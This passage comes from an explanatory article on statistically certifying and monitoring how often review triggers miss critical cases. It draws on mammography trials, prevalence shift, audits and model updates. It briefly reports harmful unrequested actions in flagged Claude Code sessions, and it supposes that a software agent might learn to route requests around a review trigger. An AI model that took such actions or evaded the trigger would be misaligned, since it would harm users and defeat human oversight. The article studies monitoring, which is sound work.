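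The laboratory results give a rough idea of whether that would happen. In the 2005 experiment, each halving of prevalence added an average of about four percentage points to the miss rate. Between prevalences of 10% and 2%, Fleck and Mitroff's students added about five. Applying both rates to the running example gives:

| Review share | Critical cases flagged | Critical share of reviewed cases | Detection rate | Critical cases caught |
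|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 3.8% | 80% (assumed) | 152 |
| 10% | 198 | 2.0% | 75–76% | 149–151 |
| 100% | 200 | 0.2% | 58–63% | 116–125 |

The table's detection rates are based on volunteers looking for hammers, so nobody should use them to plan a review department. The last row extrapolates a long way from those results, although *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind the baggage-game figures, found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency. The table also assumes that reviewers spend as long on each case as before, which they can't do if the organisation doubles the queue without hiring anyone. An organisation that widens its trigger should therefore measure the detection rate again.

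### Planting test cases

The usual way to measure a detection rate is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners who spot a fake threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

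Planted cases avoid the most laborious part of auditing a trigger, which is searching thousands of ordinary cases to find a critical one. If a reviewer catches all of 14 planted cases, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that their detection rate is above 80%. But a reviewer whose true detection rate is 90% would catch all 14 only 23% of the time. To give that reviewer an 81% chance of passing, the organisation needs to plant 82 cases and allow up to ten misses.

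In Evans and colleagues' experiment, each radiologist saw about eight test cases over nine months, about four of which showed cancer. A radiologist who caught all four could still have a miss rate of up to 53%, so the experiment could measure the miss rate of the whole practice but had too few cases to measure each radiologist's.

Testing reviewers individually also changes the detection rate being measured. If the example organisation has five reviewers, it needs 410 planted cases, more than twice as many as the real critical cases they see in a year. Planting them raises the critical share of the queue from 3.8% to 11%, which alone would lower the miss rate by six to eight percentage points at the laboratory rates. The measured detection rate then holds only while the planting continues. Testing the five as a group with 82 cases would raise the critical share to only 5.4%.

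The planted cases also have to be as hard as the real ones. A set made up only of past cases that reviewers caught is too easy, because it leaves out the ones they missed. Evans and colleagues partly solved this by including mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before screening found the cancer. In hindsight, the tumour was visible in these mammograms. They also gave every planted case a fictitious name and history, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a plant.

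Planting test cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In a study by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searching for a rare letter found more of the real targets when the session also included planted ones with feedback. In later experiments with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planted cases that resemble last year's frauds may therefore do little to help reviewers catch a new kind of fraud.

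Chen and Howe compared planting with double reading at the same total workload, using enough plants to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. Single readers with plants found more targets than pairs of readers without them, but they also seemed to raise more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless items. The comparison was small, with 14 first readers in each of two experiments. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, which makes sense when a false alarm frightens a patient and may lead to a biopsy. An organisation whose false alarms only delay a payment by an hour might accept more of them in order to find more targets.

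### Testing the whole process at once

An organisation can also count the harm that gets through the whole process, without measuring each factor separately. Comparing two processes this way is fair only if they handle similar work. Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may work on riskier systems.

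A randomised trial removes that problem. The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software never cleared a mammogram by itself, so the trial tested a way of distributing human attention and did not test decisions that no person sees.

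Radiologists knew each score, partly so that they would expect cancer where it was likely. Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, the 7% with the top score had 85% of the cancers that screening found, or one cancer for every 14 mammograms. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 mammograms. An organisation that widens its trigger could likewise keep the newly flagged cases in a separate queue, so that they don't dilute the riskiest ones.

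After 80,000 women had joined, the researchers checked whether to stop the trial early. They had set a minimum of three detected cancers per 1,000 women. The software group had 6.1 per 1,000 and the control group had 5.1. The software group also required 44% fewer readings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that screening missed. The researchers decided in advance to call the new process non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out a 20% increase, so the new process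 met the criterion.

The trial therefore rules out an increase of more than 18%, but not one of 10% or 15%. It doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. For more advanced interval cancers (stage T2 or above), the counts were 38 and 48, which by the usual approximation still allows an increase of about 20%. The share of all cancers that screening caught rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But that share can rise without any fall in the number of cancers missed, because screening finds more cancers, including some that would never have caused harm.

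The new process also passed only narrowly. The trial was large, but it recorded only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the observed ratio had been 0.90 instead of 0.88, the upper limit would have exceeded 1.20 and the new process would have failed. With this many cancers, a new process exactly as good as the old one has only about a one in four chance of meeting the 20% margin. The researchers had planned for at least 80% power, so they may have expected more interval cancers or expected the software to reduce them. An equally good process would need about 470 interval cancers per group to have an 80% chance of passing, which at Swedish rates means more than half a million women.

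The example organisation would need far longer. If its process misses 24% of critical cases and 0.2% of all cases are critical, it misses a critical case about once in every 2,100 decisions. Showing that a new process is at most 20% worse would take about two million decisions, or 20 years' worth. Ruling out a doubling of misses would take about 136,000 decisions, a little over 16 months' worth, and may be the most useful goal for such a trial.

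Even then, the trial can count only the misses that someone discovers. If half of the misses go undiscovered in both groups, the comparison is still fair but needs twice as many decisions. If the new process makes customers less likely to complain, it will look safer than it is.

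## How long does a certificate hold?

A certificate covers one frozen trigger and the population of cases that supplied its sample. Its bound holds for as long as neither changes. But organisations replace their models, critical cases become more or less common, new kinds appear, and people learn what the trigger lets through. Any of these changes can invalidate the certificate without anybody noticing.

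A language model can change some of its answers even when the model itself hasn't changed. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) reran two models on the same questions, grouped into different batches. Tiny rounding differences changed between 0.7% and 1% of the answers, nearly all of them close calls. A random sample of live decisions already includes this noise, so the noise does not invalidate a certificate.

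### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose critical cases become more common but look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. The trigger then flags the same fraction of each group. With π for the prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the fraction of harmless cases that the trigger flags, the missed mass is still $\pi m$, and

$$\text{elusion rate} = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

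Both depend on π, while *m* stays the same. In the running example, *m* is 5% and *f* is 4.8%:

| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cases a year | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed mass | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Elusion rate | 0.011% | 0.021% | 0.107% |
| Review share | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Precision | 3.8% | 7.3% | 29% |

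A certificate for the miss rate therefore still holds if only prevalence changes, but one for the missed mass or the elusion rate can fail. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* likewise notes that prevalence determines how many cases a tuberculosis test misses, however accurate the test is.

The miss rate here is the share of critical cases that the trigger fails to flag. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of the critical cases they see when such cases are rarer, so a fall in prevalence can lower the share that the whole process catches even if the trigger's miss rate stays the same.

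### When the critical cases change

When prevalence changes, other features of the population usually change too, and these can alter a test's accuracy. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease that a person has if some true value, such as blood sugar, is above a threshold. The test measures that value with some error. When the population's average falls, fewer people are ill, and a larger share of those who are ill have values close to the threshold, where a small error is enough to miss them. The miss rate therefore rises as the disease becomes rarer. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that a test's accuracy varied significantly with prevalence.

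Something similar could happen to an organisation that gets rid of its most obvious fraudsters. It would have fewer critical cases, but the remaining ones would be harder to catch, so its trigger's miss rate would rise even if the number of misses fell.

New types of critical case can do more damage, because the overall miss rate depends on the mix of types. Suppose a year brings 50 frauds of a new type on top of the usual 200 critical cases, and the trigger misses 90% of the new ones. The miss rate rises from 5% to 22% (55 of 250). Reviewers would hardly notice, because they would see 195 critical cases that year instead of 190.

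New types of cases that arise by chance may be easy or hard to catch, but people who probe a trigger will pick the hard ones. If the trigger flags payments above $50,000, a fraudster who discovers this can send two payments of $30,000. A software agent could also come to avoid the trigger, without anyone intending it, if it learns that some requests go through faster than others. A sample of past cases can't put an upper limit on the miss rate for cases that someone designs in response to the trigger.

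Some changes are visible without any labels. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before those cases, but the software raised 43% more alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. An organisation whose review queue grows this fast will probably raise its threshold or skip cases, and the certificate no longer holds after either change.

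An unusual review share is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate has changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the alerts. It is also hard to guess which changes matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, an upgrade to a more sensitive heart test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift in the data, but changes in how often another hospital ordered two other tests did cause one.

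### A triage audit under a change in prevalence

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, from May 2026, shows what can happen when people adjust a system to a new prevalence. The researchers applied two models, trained on one group of patients to predict death from lung cancer within two years, to a second group with a lower death rate. In the second group, 28 of the 123 patients (22.8%) died within two years. The system released patients it confidently expected to survive and sent everyone else to a doctor.

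The audit measured the human-review rate separately from the miss rate, which is the share of patients who died whom the system had released without review. To correct for prevalence, the researchers shifted all risk scores by the same amount (on a log-odds scale) until their average matched the death rate among 31 pilot patients. They set the threshold on 31 other patients, measured the results on the remaining 61, and averaged those results over 200 random splits.

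| Model | Method | Sent to review | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | Corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | Separate thresholds for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Radiomics (scan data) | Uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Radiomics (scan data) | Corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Radiomics (scan data) | Separate thresholds for each outcome | 98.0% | 1.9% |

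The correction more than halved the clinical model's reviews, but the system then released 39% of the patients who died. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have included 57.5% of those who died. The radiomics model's results barely changed.

The usual quality measure hid the problem. Coverage, the share of all patients whose true outcome was among those the system considered possible, only went from 91.7% to 91.0%, still above the 90% target. With a tolerated error rate α across all patients, the guaranteed coverage among those who die is only

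$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi} = 1-\frac{0.10}{0.228} \approx 56\%$$

because all the errors could fall on them.

Separate thresholds protected the patients who died, but mostly by sending nearly everyone to a doctor, because there were too few deaths to set a useful threshold. In the same study, a method designed only for changes in prevalence sent just 8% of patients to review when used with the radiomics model, and it released without review 84.5% of those who died.

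These percentages are rough, because all the splits reuse the same 28 deaths and the 39% figure has a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points across splits. But the reason for the failure applies beyond this dataset. If only the prevalence changes and the trigger stays the same, the miss rate doesn't change. Correcting the scores moves the effective threshold, which makes it a new trigger that needs a new certificate.

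### Auditing all the time

To find out whether misses are increasing, the organisation can audit a permanent random sample of its unflagged cases. It sends each unflagged case to a labeller with a fixed probability *s*, whatever the case looks like. If the trigger misses *M* critical cases a year, the chance that the audit finds at least one within *t* years is about

$$1-e^{-Mst}$$

Suppose the organisation audits 1% of the unflagged pool, or 950 cases a year. If there are ten misses a year, it finds one every ten years on average. If misses rise tenfold to 100 a year, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one within the year. The table shows what larger audits would achieve after that rise.

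| Share audited | Labels a year | Chance of finding a miss within a quarter | Within a year | Average number of misses until the audit finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 22% | 63% | 100 |
| 4% | 3,800 | 63% | 98% | 25 |
| 12% | 11,400 | 95% | over 99% | 8 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a miss within a quarter, the organisation needs to audit 12% of the pool. The last column depends only on the share audited, so a 1% audit finds on average one in every hundred missed cases, whether those hundred occur over one year or ten.

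*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random to track trends and relying on warning signs for early detection when failures are rare. Relying on warning signs is sensible for known dangers, but a new type of critical case may not show any known sign.

### When to raise the alarm

A single audited miss is not enough to show that something has changed. With a 12% audit, even an unchanged trigger would produce at least one audited miss in 26% of quarters. To weigh each new miss, the organisation needs a rule that stays valid however often it checks the results.

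Wald's sequential test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes for rare side effects of drugs, does this with a running score. If the audit has found *x* misses when λ were expected, and the organisation wants to detect an *r*-fold increase, the score is

$$x\ln r-(r-1)\lambda$$

For a tenfold increase and a 12% audit, each miss adds 2.3 points to the score and each month subtracts 0.9. The exponential of the score is an e-process, like the running bet against a bank's forecasts. If the organisation raises the alarm when the score reaches 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

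A long quiet period lowers the score, which makes the alarm harder to trigger. After a year without an audited miss, the score is −10.8, and it would take six misses in quick succession to trigger the alarm. The organisation can solve this by resetting the score to zero whenever it drops below zero. Two misses within about eight weeks then set off the alarm. With resetting, the 5% guarantee no longer holds, but false alarms would occur only about once every five years. If misses rise tenfold, the alarm has a 76% chance of going off within a quarter. It takes a little over two months on average, by which time about 18 critical cases will have escaped.

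Vaccine safety teams routinely work this way. Of the 18 monitoring studies in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, ten checked the data weekly and eleven used tests from this family. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* checked the data monthly. These teams have an advantage over the organisation, because people with serious side effects usually go to a doctor and appear in the records without an audit.

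Repeated looks are more dangerous when the aim is to show that a trigger is still good. Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who recomputes the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after every five cases and stops as soon as it falls below a 2% limit. When the true rate was exactly 2%, the auditor wrongly issued a certificate 33% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test designed for repeated looks did so 3.3% of the time. If the organisation fixes the limit in advance, this test needs 172 clean cases for a 2% limit, only 23 more than the 149 needed for a single look.

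Alarms can come late even when errors are common. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a monitor that raises an alarm only when a model's average error has significantly increased, and that stays valid while the cases keep changing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added machine labels to it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In one test, with one human label and 15 machine labels per step, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 with human labels alone. Both monitors average over the whole period since the start, so a good early record delays the alarm.

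### Models change faster than audits can judge them

AI companies release new model versions every few months. If the organisation replaces its model every six months, and one version misses critical cases at ten times the usual rate, a 1% audit has a 39% chance of finding any of its misses before the next version replaces it. For a version with the usual miss rate, the chance is 5%.

With two versions a year, certifying each one separately would also take almost twice as many labels as a single certification for the full year. The trigger catches about 95 critical cases in half a year, and certifying 90% recall on that period's cases takes about 11,300 clean labels, compared with 12,100 for a full year.

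Maintenance can shorten a certificate's life further, because each recalibration of an alert threshold creates a new trigger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) advises organisations to recalibrate at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every model update, which is reasonable advice for keeping a monitor useful. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts that fast model turnover can sometimes make a proposed use impractical.

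### Carrying evidence over to a new version

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the process can often be reused after a model changes, but claims about the model's output need new evidence if the change is material.

Stored cases are especially useful because the organisation can run the new trigger on them. Suppose it runs both versions on last year's 100,000 cases. The new trigger flags 4,600 of the 5,000 cases that the old one flagged, and 400 others. Reviewers have already labelled the 400 dropped cases, three of which were critical. They label the 400 newly flagged cases and find two critical ones. The new trigger therefore misses one more critical case than the old one. If the old trigger's certificate allowed up to 21 misses, the new one misses at most 22, and its recall on last year's cases is at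 least 89.6% (189 of 211). The comparison took 400 new labels instead of 12,100.

An audit comparing two versions needs fewer labels if it ignores the cases on which they agree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, develops this idea into a test that stays valid however often the results are checked. In experiments on 785 pairs of models, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled regardless of agreement. The difference between two versions' error rates can't exceed the fraction of cases on which they disagree, and for 56% of harmless updates that fraction was so small that the audit needed no labels. Auditing without labels is less useful for rare cases. Ruling out ten extra misses among 100,000 decisions this way would require the versions to disagree on fewer than ten.

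Reusing stored cases also introduces bias. If the organisation keeps only the 190 critical cases that the old trigger caught, the new trigger misses three of them (1.6%), but it misses 11 of all 200 critical cases from last year (5.5%). The stored cases also lack new types of fraud, and they lose their value as a test if the team uses them to tune the new version.

Stored files may bias a test towards the old version's way of working. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied software that zooms in on parts of a screen before deciding where to click. To save effort when testing a new model, they had it read the views the old model had chosen. This replay worked well on most tasks, but it tended to underestimate the new model where none of the old model's zoomed views contained the target. A fraud file that holds only the records the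 old system looked up has the same limitation. No skill clearly changed from helpful to harmful with the new models, so the study couldn't test whether replay would detect such a change.

An update can also change answers outside the part of a system it was meant to change, so retesting only that part is risky. Usama and Qadir trained models to file science and technology news under business. One model filed 83% of these articles under business, but 22% of its answers on other tasks also changed. Across their updates for a single subject or rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were within the intended scope. Checking only average accuracy can miss these unintended changes. A medical update changed 9.9% of one model's answers outside medicine, while accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points.

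A new version that scores better on old data may not be better. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the common practice of accepting any update that improves the validation score. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on fresh data or made things worse. Among accepted updates that gained half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Selecting each update on one dataset and judging it on another, and requiring the lower bound of the gain to exceed a margin, cut the overall share to 1.7% or less.

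Small losses can also add up over many updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep" and found that it occurred frequently in simulations of simple approval rules. If each new trigger may have a miss rate one percentage point higher than the last, five updates can take it from 5% to 10% without breaking the rule. Balachandran limits the risk of *any* wrong approval to 5% by dividing that 5% among all future updates, with ever smaller shares. On a schedule that Usama and Qadir use, a zero-failure test for a 5% miss-rate limit needs 69 critical cases for the first update and 158 for the tenth. But losses the rule allows can still add up. To prevent that, the organisation should compare every version with the same fixed limit, not just with its predecessor.

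### What the law asks for

Laws on monitoring give little guidance on how much evidence is enough. *Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation, but sets no sample size, miss rate or detection time. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), with a new date of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release.

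As Usama and Qadir explain, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes through learning if the provider specified them in the original one, and the FDA lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance. Both rules assume that someone can show an update changed only what the provider had declared.
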